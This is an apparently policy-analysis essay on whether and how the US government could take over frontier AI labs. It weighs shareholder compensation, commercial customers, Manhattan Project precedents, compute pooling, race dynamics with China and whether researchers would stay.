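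A listed company's share price is the obvious evidence of its value, but it can change a great deal in a few days. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's shares traded at around $82 in late November and above $110 a week later. The $1.5 trillion valuation implies about 18 billion shares, so the rise would have added about $500 billion to the purchase price.

Even the number of shares is debatable. Just before the sale, Sorace (2026) gave a valuation of up to $1.02 trillion in *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation*. A day later, Dina (2026) gave $1.4 trillion in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*. At the top asking price of $78 a share, those figures imply about 13 billion and 18 billion shares. The larger count probably includes shares that employees have a right to receive or buy later, and the employees would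 surely want compensation for those too.

Now suppose a lab has 10 billion shares that trade at $100, so that it is worth $1 trillion.

| What happens | Price on the day of the taking | Likely compensation |
|---|---|---|
| The government takes the lab at once | $100 | $1 trillion |
| AI shares fall by 40 percent, and then the government takes the lab | $60 | $600 billion |
| AI shares fall by 40 percent, the government announces a takeover, and the lab's price drops further before the taking | $45 | About $600 billion |

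The shareholders are $400 billion worse off in the second case than in the first, and they have no claim for the difference because the market caused it. A government that expected a crash would save a lot of money by waiting.

In the third case, a court would try to exclude the announcement's effect on the share price. That effect could go either way, since investors would bid the shares up if they expected a generous settlement and sell them if they feared a long court fight. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1943) that landowners could not claim an increase in value caused by the government's own project. In *United States v. Virginia Electric and Power* (1961), it applied the same principle to a loss in value caused by the prospect of a taking. A court would therefore start from the $60 price before the announcement. If other AI shares had since fallen another 10 percent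 for unrelated reasons, it might settle on $54 a share, or $540 billion in total.

Separating the causes would be much harder with a real lab. The usual method compares the company's shares with those of similar companies, but a takeover of OpenAI would also frighten investors in Anthropic and Alphabet, who might expect their companies to be next. Those shares could no longer be used to estimate what would have happened without the takeover. A court would also have to decide when the government became committed to buying the lab. The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic in 2026 were not steps toward buying the company, so a court might well not adjust the price for any damage they did.

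If a lab had already failed, its shareholders might get nothing. In 2008 the government took nearly 80 percent of the insurer AIG in exchange for a rescue loan. A judge ruled in 2015 that this was illegal but awarded no damages, because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court later held that the shareholder who sued had no right to bring the claim.

### What would happen to the customers

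OpenAI said in September 2026 that its products had 1.2 billion weekly users. Anthropic depends more on businesses, which paid $13.1 billion of its $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of the year. Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. A government that bought either company would have to run, sell or close the company's commercial business.

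Continuing to run the commercial chatbot business would keep revenue coming in. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, well above what it spent on compute. But a federal agency would then hold the private conversations of a very large number of people, and officials would have to answer for whatever the chatbot told voters about a candidate. Foreign customers might also leave. After the government intervened over Anthropic's models in June, Fortune (2026) suggested that these customers could drift toward home-grown alternatives, and state ownership would give them a stronger reason to switch.

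The government could instead keep the researchers and sell the subscriptions and business contracts, which would recover part of the purchase price. A buyer would not pay much without a supply of new models, because its product would be outdated within months. If the state lab promised to supply each new model, it would still be working to a commercial schedule, which is one of the things a takeover might be meant to end. The obvious bidders would include Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and a sale to one of them would leave the industry even more concentrated.

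Closing the business would free its compute for government work. It would also end revenue of about $68 billion a year, at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, while most of the payments to cloud companies continued. Software companies that had built Claude into their products would have to switch to Google or to open-weight models, some of them Chinese. The government would still have to compensate shareholders for the value of the business it closed.

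### Splitting research from operations

If Congress split the labs as Schneier and Sanders propose, local or regional bodies would own the computing side, and regulators would let them charge users enough to pay for new infrastructure. Congress would fund the research side. Schneier and Sanders point out that it already oversees about $200 billion of research and development, with very little of that going to frontier AI.

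The labs rent most of the computers they use, so the new computing utility would start with few of its own. It would mainly hold contracts with Amazon, Microsoft and other companies, which would keep profiting from it. To own its infrastructure the way a water company owns its pipes, the utility would also have to buy data centers.

The research side would lose the money that now supports it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and lost more than $8 billion, a gap that investors covered. In November 2026 investors bought another $119.5 billion of its shares, including $26 billion sold privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies. Nobody can buy shares in a federal agency, so Congress would have to make up the difference. Anthropic's compute alone, at nearly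 $40 billion a year, would take up a fifth of the $200 billion research portfolio. Compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year (You), and one more year at that pace would bring it to around $160 billion.

Schneier and Sanders partly answer this objection by proposing less training. Rival labs would no longer duplicate each other's work, and the government would limit training according to its costs and public benefits. They also propose nationalization only if the market rejects the labs, and by then investors would have stopped paying for the research. The objection is much weaker in that case, although the public lab would probably be much smaller than the private one it replaced.

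By early December 2026, investors had not rejected either company. Anthropic had just completed a record share sale, and a government buying it then would have had to pay a price that also reflected investors' high expectations.

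## Whether a takeover would speed up or slow down the work

A government takeover would probably slow frontier AI research for months, and perhaps for a year or more. It could speed the work up later, mainly by giving one project the chips that rival labs now use separately. The fourth premise, that the work would go at least as fast as in private hands, therefore depends on whether speed means how soon the government starts, how quickly it merges the organizations it takes over, or how fast the merged project runs. The Manhattan Project was slow to start, took about ten months to change hands, and then ran extremely fast.

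### The wartime timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 21, 1939 | President Roosevelt's Uranium Committee meets for the first time |
| February 1940 | The committee hands out its first money, $6,000 |
| June 1940 | Vannevar Bush's new research committee absorbs the Uranium Committee |
| July 1941 | A British report concludes that a bomb is feasible |
| January 19, 1942 | Roosevelt approves the effort to build one |
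| June 17, 1942 | Roosevelt gives the Army the job of building the plants |
| September 17, 1942 | Leslie Groves takes charge |
| December 2, 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| May 1, 1943 | OSRD's part in the project ends |
| February 2, 1945 | Los Alamos receives its first plutonium from Hanford |
| July 16, 1945 | The Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb |

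The government spent about 35 months deciding whether and how to build a bomb before Groves took over, then about 34 months building it under him.

Some of the first half went to necessary physics research. In 1939 even Fermi thought an atomic bomb unlikely. But the Uranium Committee was also slow. At its second meeting, in April 1940, it agreed to continue only on a small scale, a step or two at a time, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. By early 1941 Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, was campaigning for a faster program. Bush then asked the National Academy of Sciences for two reviews, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Energy Department's official short history. Both disappointed him because neither held out the prospect of anything useful in time for the war. The British report of July 1941 did, and it included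 specific plans for a bomb in about two years.

The transfer from OSRD to the Army, which lasted from June 1942 to May 1943, went better than the start. Fermi's team produced its chain reaction midway through. The Army mostly replaced OSRD's contracts with its own, so the scientists kept working in the same laboratories on the same problems. But the project drifted in the summer of 1942. Colonel James Marshall, the first officer in charge, put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once, and nobody had the job of settling such disagreements. Groves chose the site two days after his appointment.

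### What made the project fast, and what cost it time

In those first two days, Groves also got the project a higher priority for materials, which mattered because the war had created shortages of nearly everything. When the magnets at Oak Ridge needed more copper than the country could spare, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury and wound the coils with it.

The project also gained from pursuing several ways of producing bomb material at once. It dropped one, the centrifuge, in November 1942. None of the other uranium methods worked well enough alone, so Groves eventually ran them in sequence, with one plant's slightly enriched uranium feeding the next. Meanwhile, the reactors at Hanford made the plutonium for the Trinity bomb. If the project had relied only on the method favored in late 1942, it might well have had no bomb in 1945.

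Finally, Groves could make people decide. In October 1942 he gave the Chicago scientists a week to settle on a reactor design, telling them that a wrong decision was better than none. Secrecy helped him, since few politicians knew enough to object.

To save time, Groves skipped the pilot plants, the small trial versions that manufacturers normally build first. The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge separated uranium with huge ovals of magnets and vacuum tanks, which the staff called racetracks. In January 1943 Groves demanded that the first racetrack run by July 1. It started that fall, but its tanks leaked, its welds failed and its magnet coils shorted out, and he shut it down in December. The first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Gosling blames the breakdowns on the missing trial stage, though building a pilot plant first might have taken even longer.

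Excluding the Navy caused a worse delay. Roosevelt wanted the Army to run the project without the Navy, where the physicist Philip Abelson was enriching uranium by a simpler method using steam-heated pipes. Bush and James Conant saw reports of his work in the summer of 1942 and thought it would take too long. Groves lost track of it until J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote to him in April 1944. Groves ordered a plant that June, nearly two years after Bush and Conant saw the reports, even though Abelson already worked for the government. The plant began operating in March 1945.

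In December 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. The Trinity test came about two weeks after that period ended, so the work went about as fast as the people in charge had hoped. But a takeover of AI labs would add much less of what made that pace possible. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are already pursuing the same goal separately, each has a chief executive who can force a decision, and none is held up for lack of a few thousand dollars. Priority for chips and power would be new, but the government could provide that under the Defense Production Act without taking over a lab.

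### How large a model a national project could train

The best case for a faster project rests on computing power. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates that an American national project could complete a training run of 2e29 operations (a 2 followed by 29 zeros) by the end of 2027. An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition. The run would be about 10,000 times as large as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 500 times as large as the one for xAI's Grok 3, the largest Berg and Ho knew of in July 2025.

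They reached the figure in two ways. In the first, the government spends 0.8 percent of national output a year, the share the Apollo program took at its peak. That comes to $244 billion a year for three years:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 22 billion operations per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2e29

The first 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with a dollar buying 30 percent more computing each year. The 22 billion is for Nvidia's H100 chip, and 8.64 million seconds is 100 days of training. The 0.4 is included because chips in a large cluster reach only about 40 percent of their top speed, and the final 2 because a less precise number format doubles the speed.

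In the second method, the government gathers the chips that American companies would own anyway. Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales and got the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3e29 operations in 100 days. Their headline figure lies between the two results.

A single site for all those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho did not think this would delay the project for long, because energy companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could put the project's orders first. They also suggested requisitioning power from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act. The act no longer allows requisitioning, so the government would have to use priority orders.

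On these assumptions, a national project would put computing about two years ahead of schedule. Roughly one of those years would come from pooling compute, because the largest single project would then have four to five times as much, and compute has been growing about fourfold a year.

The growth of 2026 has made the assumption about money out of date. Three years at $244 billion a year comes to $732 billion, roughly what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend on equipment in 2026 alone. The government could still bring the chips together, but it would no longer be adding more money than companies could raise themselves.

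The date has also become much harder to meet. A 100-day run that ends by December 31, 2027, has to begin by late September. A government that took over the labs in December 2026 would therefore have less than ten months to collect the chips, connect them and prepare the run. The Army needed longer than that to take over OSRD's fission contracts. Berg and Ho warn that a very large run needs smaller trial runs first, which take time however much money is available. They also warn that a war over Taiwan, where companies make most of the advanced chips, could both set off a national project and cut its chip supply. A run that used all 27 million chips would leave none for the people and companies that use AI every day, so the real project would have to use fewer chips or cut off its customers.

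### Where the delays would come from today

Nobody has merged rival AI labs, so there is little data on how long it would take. Barnett and Scher list about 400 questions that still need research, including how a national project would bring in other developers. Some of the separate steps have been timed.

Security vetting is one source of delay. The Defense Department took 18 months to grant a Top Secret facility clearance to Anthropic, a single company that wanted one. Individual Top Secret clearances have typically taken more than six months recently, and noncitizens generally cannot get them. A determined official can shorten the process. In July 1943, Groves ordered his security officers to clear Oppenheimer regardless of what they had on him, several months after Oppenheimer had begun running Los Alamos. Letting hundreds of researchers start before they were vetted would save a lot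 of time, but better protection against spies is one of the main reasons people give for a national project.

Procurement can take even longer. In July 2018 the Pentagon asked for bids on JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It chose Microsoft in October 2019, Amazon sued, and a judge halted the work in February 2020. The Pentagon canceled the contract in July 2021, leaving it without the cloud service three years after it had asked for bids. The law allows faster purchases in an emergency, and OSRD's contractors started work on the basis of a letter. A national AI project would probably get similar treatment if Congress believed in it, but its contracts would be far larger than JEDI, which would give the losing companies more reason to sue.

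The government would also have to combine the labs' code and teams. Each lab has its own training software, which can take years to build, and its own data and ways of testing a model. The closest example is Google's merger of its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, which it announced in April 2023. The combined lab released its first Gemini model that December. Eight months is fairly quick, but both labs already belonged to Google, used its chips and answered to the same chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic share none of that, and several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with how it was run.

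Lawsuits might stop a takeover or hardly slow it, depending on what they are about. At Hanford, many landowners sued the Army over the price of their land, and the officer in charge settled because time mattered more to the project than money. Shareholders who disputed only their compensation could likewise argue for years while the researchers carried on. A challenge to the government's authority would be a greater threat to the takeover. The steel companies brought such a challenge in 1952 and got their mills back within about eight weeks. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which concerns much milder measures, produced its first final ruling after more than five months and was still going on in late November.

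These durations overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the delay. Researchers can keep working while officials check their backgrounds, if the government lets them. A takeover that left each lab in place under its own managers might delay the work by a few weeks. But it would also keep the labs' chips, code and teams separate, losing most of the gain from pooling them.

### What a six-month standstill would cost

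Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it reported that the leading score had been rising about 14 points a year. If a takeover stopped progress for six months, the leading score would end up about 7 points lower than if it had kept rising at that rate.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, 5 points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the government took over only Anthropic and the lab's work stopped for six months, a rival at 169 that kept to the trend would gain 7 points and reach 176, leaving Anthropic 2 points behind.

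The example assumes a complete standstill, which is unlikely because some researchers would keep working even in a badly managed merger. It also relies on an average trend, which Claude Fable 5.2 beat. A point on the index has no fixed value, so nobody can convert 7 points into lost discoveries or dollars. As AI takes on more of the labs' research, losing a month may set research back further than it did in the past.

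The example also ignores whatever the government gains afterward. Pooling the chips would be worth about a year of growth in compute, but progress also comes from better methods and data. If compute accounted for half of the yearly rise, a share assumed only for the arithmetic, pooling would be worth about 7 points, just enough to make up for the six months. A longer standstill would leave the project behind where the separate labs would have been, and a shorter one would leave it ahead.

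If the government took over all the American labs, the rival in the example would have to be foreign. A delay of several months would then not put any American lab behind another, and it would matter mainly because of China.

### Whether a single project could afford to slow down

Some people would welcome a national project because it might go slower. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine this idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would have no domestic competitors pushing it to hurry. It might also get further ahead of China by pooling compute. With a two-year lead, it could stop for a year to check that its systems were safe and still be first. Davidson and Hadshar think a pause would be most valuable after AI roughly matches people and before it far exceeds them.

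They are not convinced by the argument themselves. Teams inside one project may race each other, and the government could restrain competing companies by regulation instead. Bureaucracy and a loss of new ideas might use up the lead from pooling, though they do not estimate how much of it. China might respond by merging its own labs, perhaps more efficiently. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop when stopping mattered. Their best guess, which they hold loosely, is that centralization would do more harm than good, mostly because it would concentrate so much power.

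A project would also need a way to slow down that did not depend on how its leaders felt at the time. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether such a project should exist, but proposes formal checkpoints where the project would need positive evidence that the next stage was safe before going on. It also proposes that both technical staff and leaders be able to call an emergency pause. Such a project would sometimes deliberately move more slowly than a private lab, and someone who wanted that would have no reason to defend the fourth premise.

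The strongest reply is that foreign rivals could steal the research or attack the project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two beliefs that people who want to race usually hold: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know it. If both are true, China would have to treat an American project as a threat to its survival. It could try to steal the research, which would shrink the American lead. If security was too good for that, China would have more reason to sabotage the project or attack its data centers. Strict security would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, which are easier to hit.

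Katzke and Futerman think the United States could escape this danger in only three ways. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but it could hardly hide the power plants and chip orders. Or China might leave the project alone because it expected to win, but only if the race was close, which would leave no time for caution.

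They compare the choice to a trust dilemma, a situation in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to show restraint too. Their illustrative payoffs for one state are:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

A state does much better by holding back than by racing if the other state also holds back (a payoff of 10 against 2), and slightly better by racing if the other state races (1 against 0). Each side would therefore stop if it could check that the other had stopped, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman favor an agreement with inspections.

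The outcome depends on how much each side trusts the other. In another of the paper's examples, American leaders believe that if they build a superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance they will lose control of it, and that if they don't, there is a 20 percent chance China will build one. They consider both outcomes equally disastrous, so they build it. If inspections reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, they would do better to wait. A sudden American takeover of its AI labs would more likely raise that chance, because Chinese officials would take it as a sign that the race had begun.

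An attack seems less likely than the theory implies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, that a strike might not stop a rival's program, and that both countries have nuclear weapons. They think leaders might take the risk anyway if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very fast. Theft and a faster Chinese program are more plausible responses, and either would reduce the lead that was supposed to make a pause possible. The lead is also hard to measure, so it would be difficult to tell how long a project could pause without losing it.

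Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that took over the country's labs to win a race with China might start that race.

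## Whether researchers would stay

Most researchers would probably stay through the first months of a takeover that changed little about their pay, colleagues or work. Many would leave if the takeover brought civil service salaries, long security checks and orders about what to research. The wartime record is more encouraging about recruiting people than about keeping them when the terms change. A government that takes over an AI lab starts with a full staff, so the fifth premise is mostly about keeping people.

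### Why scientists joined in the 1940s

Many physicists joined the bomb project because they feared that Germany, where Werner Heisenberg still worked, would build an atomic bomb first. The fear was also personal for refugees. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin in 1933, helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Hans Bethe lost his university post in Germany in 1933 because his mother came from a Jewish family. Enrico Fermi left Italy in 1938, after Mussolini's racial laws put his Jewish wife at risk.

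Colleagues mattered too. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who recruited the scientists for Los Alamos, wanted people he already knew. Robert Wilson's whole team at Princeton signed up together, having just lost its own project to a competing method of separating uranium. According to Seidel's *"Military Laboratory" Evolves into Academic Outpost*, James Conant got permission from a scientist's employer before Oppenheimer made an offer. If the scientist hesitated, Conant, General Leslie Groves, or both wrote to tell him how important the sacrifice was.

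Recruiters could give scientists some idea of the work, but administrators and technicians had to accept jobs without knowing the place or the purpose, according to *Los Alamos: Beginning of an Era*, a short history of the laboratory.

Hardly anyone joined Los Alamos for the money. The laboratory generally matched a scientist's old salary. Professors, whose pay normally covered ten months, got a fifth more for working all twelve. Almost no raises went to anyone earning more than $400 a month (around $7,000 in today's money). People from industry therefore earned more than professors doing similar work, and some technicians earned more than young scientists.

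The draft was a stronger incentive to stay. The average scientist or technician at Los Alamos was under thirty, so most of the men could expect the Army to call them up if they left. By the end of the war the Manhattan Project had handled more than 60,000 deferment actions, many of them presumably renewals for the same people.

Even with these advantages, Los Alamos got only 15 of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer set out to recruit. Some employers refused to let people leave, including Harvard, even though Conant was its president.

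Fear of Germany did more to recruit scientists than to keep them. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. He is the only scientist known to have quit for that reason. Nearly everyone else kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945. They were within months of finishing, the war with Japan continued, and most of their friends were there. An AI researcher who joined a lab to cure diseases might likewise stay for some time after the government changed the lab's purpose.

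### The plan to put scientists in uniform

Groves originally wanted Los Alamos to be a military laboratory, with its scientists commissioned as Army officers. Oppenheimer agreed, although he feared that a military chain of command would make poor scientific decisions, according to *Establishing Los Alamos*, from the Energy Department's technical information office (OSTI).

The plan to have scientists take military commissions nearly ruined Oppenheimer's recruiting. In January 1943 he told Conant that of the men he had approached, only Robert Bacher had agreed to come. Bacher was a Cornell physicist then working on radar at MIT. On January 30 Bacher and I. I. Rabi, the radar laboratory's deputy director, met Oppenheimer at the Biltmore Hotel in New York, along with the physicists Edwin McMillan and Luis Alvarez. Bacher asked who would have final authority over the new laboratory, and Oppenheimer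 was slow to answer. Bacher later recalled that the others were "horrified" when they learned about the commissions.

The scientists argued that military control of the laboratory would cause friction and damage morale. They mainly objected that officers have to follow orders, so the laboratory would lose its scientific autonomy whenever a superior gave an instruction. Bacher and Bethe had worked with Army officers on radar and thought a military organization would be too inflexible. Oppenheimer warned Conant that the plan would drive away the MIT physicists and probably some people who had already agreed to come.

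Groves would not give up Army control completely, so he and Conant offered a compromise in the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943), dated February 25. The University of California would run the laboratory on a strictly civilian basis during the experimental work. Once large and dangerous tests began, no earlier than January 1, 1944, the scientific and engineering staff would be commissioned officers. Civilians could expect offers of commissions but did not have to accept them. Under the letter, Oppenheimer was responsible for the scientific work and for making sure the civilian staff followed the secrecy rules, while an Army commander was responsible for the soldiers, the living quarters and the guards. Oppenheimer could show the letter to people he wanted to recruit.

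Bacher accepted but submitted his resignation at the same time, effective the day the laboratory became military. Bethe came to head the theoretical division. Rabi stayed at MIT and worked for Los Alamos as a consultant. January 1944 passed without Groves raising the subject again, and none of these recruits ever wore a uniform.

The physicists could win this argument because they had rare skills and already had important war work to go back to. They accepted many other restrictions. The Army fenced the town, opened their mail and for a year and a half largely forbade them to travel or see friends outside. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, however, resigned within months over Groves's efforts to limit what scientists could tell each other. Restrictions on private life were apparently easier to accept than interference with the science. A state AI lab might therefore keep many of its people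 despite strict security, as long as researchers they respected still made the technical decisions. But a government that took over a lab to change its direction would want to make some of those decisions itself.

The question of putting scientists in uniform may come up again. In September 2026, President Trump suggested an "AI Force" and compared it to the Space Force, but offered few details about its mission, authority or place in the government (Graham, 2026, *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?*). An AI Force that hired its own people would cause little trouble at the labs, but if it tried to commission OpenAI's staff, it would probably meet the same objections Groves did.

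### The drafted technicians

Los Alamos ended up with many people in uniform anyway, but they were mostly young draftees. In October 1943 the Army began sending soldiers with technical skills from its Special Engineer Detachment. According to Seidel's *Scientists in Uniform*, the detachment had nearly 475 men at the laboratory by the end of that year and 1,823 in 1945, when 42 percent of the laboratory's staff were in uniform. About 29 percent of the detachment's men had college degrees, and a few had doctorates. When the War Department stopped deferring employees under 22 in February 1944, the Army drafted some of the laboratory's young civilians and sent them straight back as soldiers.

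They worked under much worse terms than the civilians beside them. They lived in barracks and could not bring their wives to Los Alamos or nearby towns. At first they had to get up at dawn for inspection and drill after working late into the night. George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives division, threatened to resign over how the Army treated them. Conditions improved after the detachment got a new commander in August 1944.

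Richard Feynman supervised soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. He got permission to tell them, and by his account they then worked nights and invented faster methods. Feynman liked a good story and may have embellished this one. Still, it suggests that the Army could order people to run the machines but got far more from them once they understood why the work mattered.

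Few of the draftees stayed once they had a choice. *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961), written in 1946 and 1947, describes the enlisted men's attitude after the war as "complete apathy and indifference". The machine shops had employed up to 120 enlisted machinists, and about 30 members of the detachment returned to their old jobs there as civilians.

### The departures after August 1945

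*Los Alamos* reports that the laboratory's staff fell from 3,000 at its wartime peak to a low of about 1,000 in the fall of 1945. That drop overstates how many people chose to quit. Norris Bradbury, who replaced Oppenheimer as director that October, expected the staff to shrink to about a third of its wartime size anyway, because the soldiers would go home and there was no housing for civilian replacements with families.

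The loss of senior scientists was more serious. Truslow and Smith list eight people who had led the laboratory's seven technical divisions, including Fermi, Bethe, Bacher and Kistiakowsky. All eight left between November 1, 1945, and February 8, 1946. Technical work nearly stopped in the months after the war. OSTI notes that many scientists experienced in making weapons also left, at a time when the country had very few bombs.

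People left for ordinary reasons as well as moral ones. Universities wanted their professors back and offered better salaries, and graduate students wanted to finish their degrees. Nobody knew what the laboratory would be for. One group, led by a senior scientist, thought it should close and become a monument, while others wanted it to do only peaceful research. Residents also resented the way the Army ran the town. In February 1946 the water pipes froze for weeks and trucks had to haul water from the Rio Grande, which drove out more people.

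Bradbury saved the laboratory by offering people incentives to stay and later pressing them to decide. He first waived the wartime limits on pay case by case, then introduced a new salary scale in February 1946. The laboratory helped useful soldiers get an early discharge if they agreed to stay for at least six months as civilians, and it hired many departed scientists as consultants. In May Bradbury announced that from September the laboratory would no longer pay for people's journeys home. This forced anyone still undecided to choose, and the staff stabilized.

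The laboratory prepared atomic bombs for tests at Bikini that summer, and the bombs worked about as well as the one dropped on Nagasaki. In August Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which gave the laboratory a future. In *Los Alamos Science* (1983), the physicist Louis Rosen called Oppenheimer the laboratory's founder and Bradbury its savior.

In November 1946 Bradbury wrote to the new Atomic Energy Commission on behalf of his senior staff to ask for civilian management. He warned that under the Army the laboratory would not "retain or attract personnel adequate for the tasks facing it". He stood to gain independence from the change, but he was also speaking from a year of trying to hire people.

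A takeover of an AI lab would come in the middle of the work, so researchers would not leave because the job felt finished, as they did at Los Alamos. They would, however, have several of the other reasons to leave at once: better offers elsewhere, doubt about the lab's purpose and dislike of the new management. Los Alamos recovered within about a year because deputies knew how to build a bomb that already worked. It also had no American competitor that could hire its staff to do the same work. An AI lab that kept its deputies might likewise keep its current model running, but that would not be enough to stay at the frontier, where the next model matters more.

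### Pay and shares

Matching a researcher's salary, which was cheap in 1943, would be expensive now. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Meta offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million over several years.

| Position | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| Scientist at Los Alamos, 1943 | Roughly the person's previous salary |
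| Federal employee on the main civil service scale, 2026 | At most $197,200 |
| Employee of a federal contractor, 2025 | About $670,000 that the contractor can normally charge to the government |
| OpenAI employee, 2025 | About $1.5 million in stock on average, plus salary |

The government could still afford to match these terms. Paying 2,000 researchers $1.5 million each would cost $3 billion a year, less than a tenth of what Anthropic was spending on compute in the fall of 2026. The government would need special authority to pay civil servants that much, and Congress might dislike giving them nearly four times the president's salary. A government-owned, contractor-operated lab would avoid the civil service scale, as Los Alamos did when the University of California paid its scientists. Agencies may also make exceptions to the limit on contractor pay for scientists and engineers. The government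 therefore wouldn't have to cut salaries to civil service levels, as Schneier and Sanders propose, and doing so seems bad for retention.

A government purchase could also weaken employees' financial reasons to stay. Employees often have to stay for several years before they own all the shares a lab has promised them. If the government bought the company at its market price, it would pay staff in cash for the shares they already owned, and they could no longer gain from a rise in the share price. Some would have enough money never to work again. The government could replace the promised shares with cash payments on the same dates, but these would give staff a reason to stay only until the last payment. Anthropic's stock market listing has already made it easier for some employees to become rich and leave, so a takeover would not be the only cause of such departures.

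### Citizenship and clearances

Many of the best AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. The think tank MacroPolo used papers from a leading conference in 2022 to identify top researchers at American universities and companies. It found that 38 percent had earned their first degrees in China and 37 percent in the United States. The New York Times reported in 2025 that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its superintelligence lab were immigrants, and that seven had been born in China.

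Naturalized US citizens can get security clearances, although close relatives abroad may complicate the process. Noncitizens can get at most limited access to particular Secret information. A national project that required Top Secret clearances would therefore shut out some researchers who wanted to stay and keep many others waiting.

The Manhattan Project was more flexible. The law classed Fermi, an Italian, as an enemy alien when the United States entered the war, but he went on to lead the team that built the first reactor and became a citizen only in 1944. The project was also too flexible to be safe. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who came to Los Alamos with the British group, was a spy. A government that wanted both the talent and better protection against spies might have to divide the staff and keep noncitizens on less sensitive research, but Condon resigned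 over barriers of that kind.

Researchers may face stricter rules even without a takeover. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a Trump directive in June 2026 called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to guard frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries. If researchers have already accepted security checks under private management, a government takeover would shock them less.

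### Where they could go

A researcher who leaves a California lab can usually join a competitor the next day, because state law voids most noncompete agreements. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that Anthropic still employed 80 percent of its hires after two years, Google DeepMind 78 percent and OpenAI 67 percent. Even without a takeover, these labs lost a fifth to a third of new employees within two years.

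If the government took over one lab, the others would have an excellent chance to recruit its staff. If it took over all of them, researchers would lose their most obvious alternatives and more would stay, but some would retire, start companies in permitted fields or go abroad. Google DeepMind already does much of its work in London, where it can hold some staff to noncompete agreements. These would delay their moves to competitors but would not make them work for the US government.

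A noncitizen researcher on the common H-1B work visa generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. He may stay in a state lab reluctantly because quitting is so risky. But noncitizens would also find it hardest to get a clearance, and if the lab then let him go, he might have to take his knowledge to another country.

Chinese-born researchers have mostly stayed in the United States so far. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at such institutions in 2025. They stayed while the work was private and mostly open to them. One physicist, Yao Shunyu, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, partly because of Anthropic's hostile statements about China. He is only one person, but many of his colleagues would have to accept much more than hostile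 statements if they worked on a project designed to beat China.

### What researchers say and what they do

The government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic prompted the clearest recent protests, in which employees of competing companies, unusually, sided with Anthropic against the government. In February hundreds of Google employees and dozens at OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, supporting Anthropic's limits on military use. In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting the company.

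But the signers objected to particular uses of AI, and many might have been content to work for the government on other things. Signing a letter is also much easier than quitting. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February, and although its robotics chief, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over it, no mass departure followed. Similarly, in 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video, but only about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google still decided not to renew the contract, so protest can change what a company does even when nearly everybody stays.

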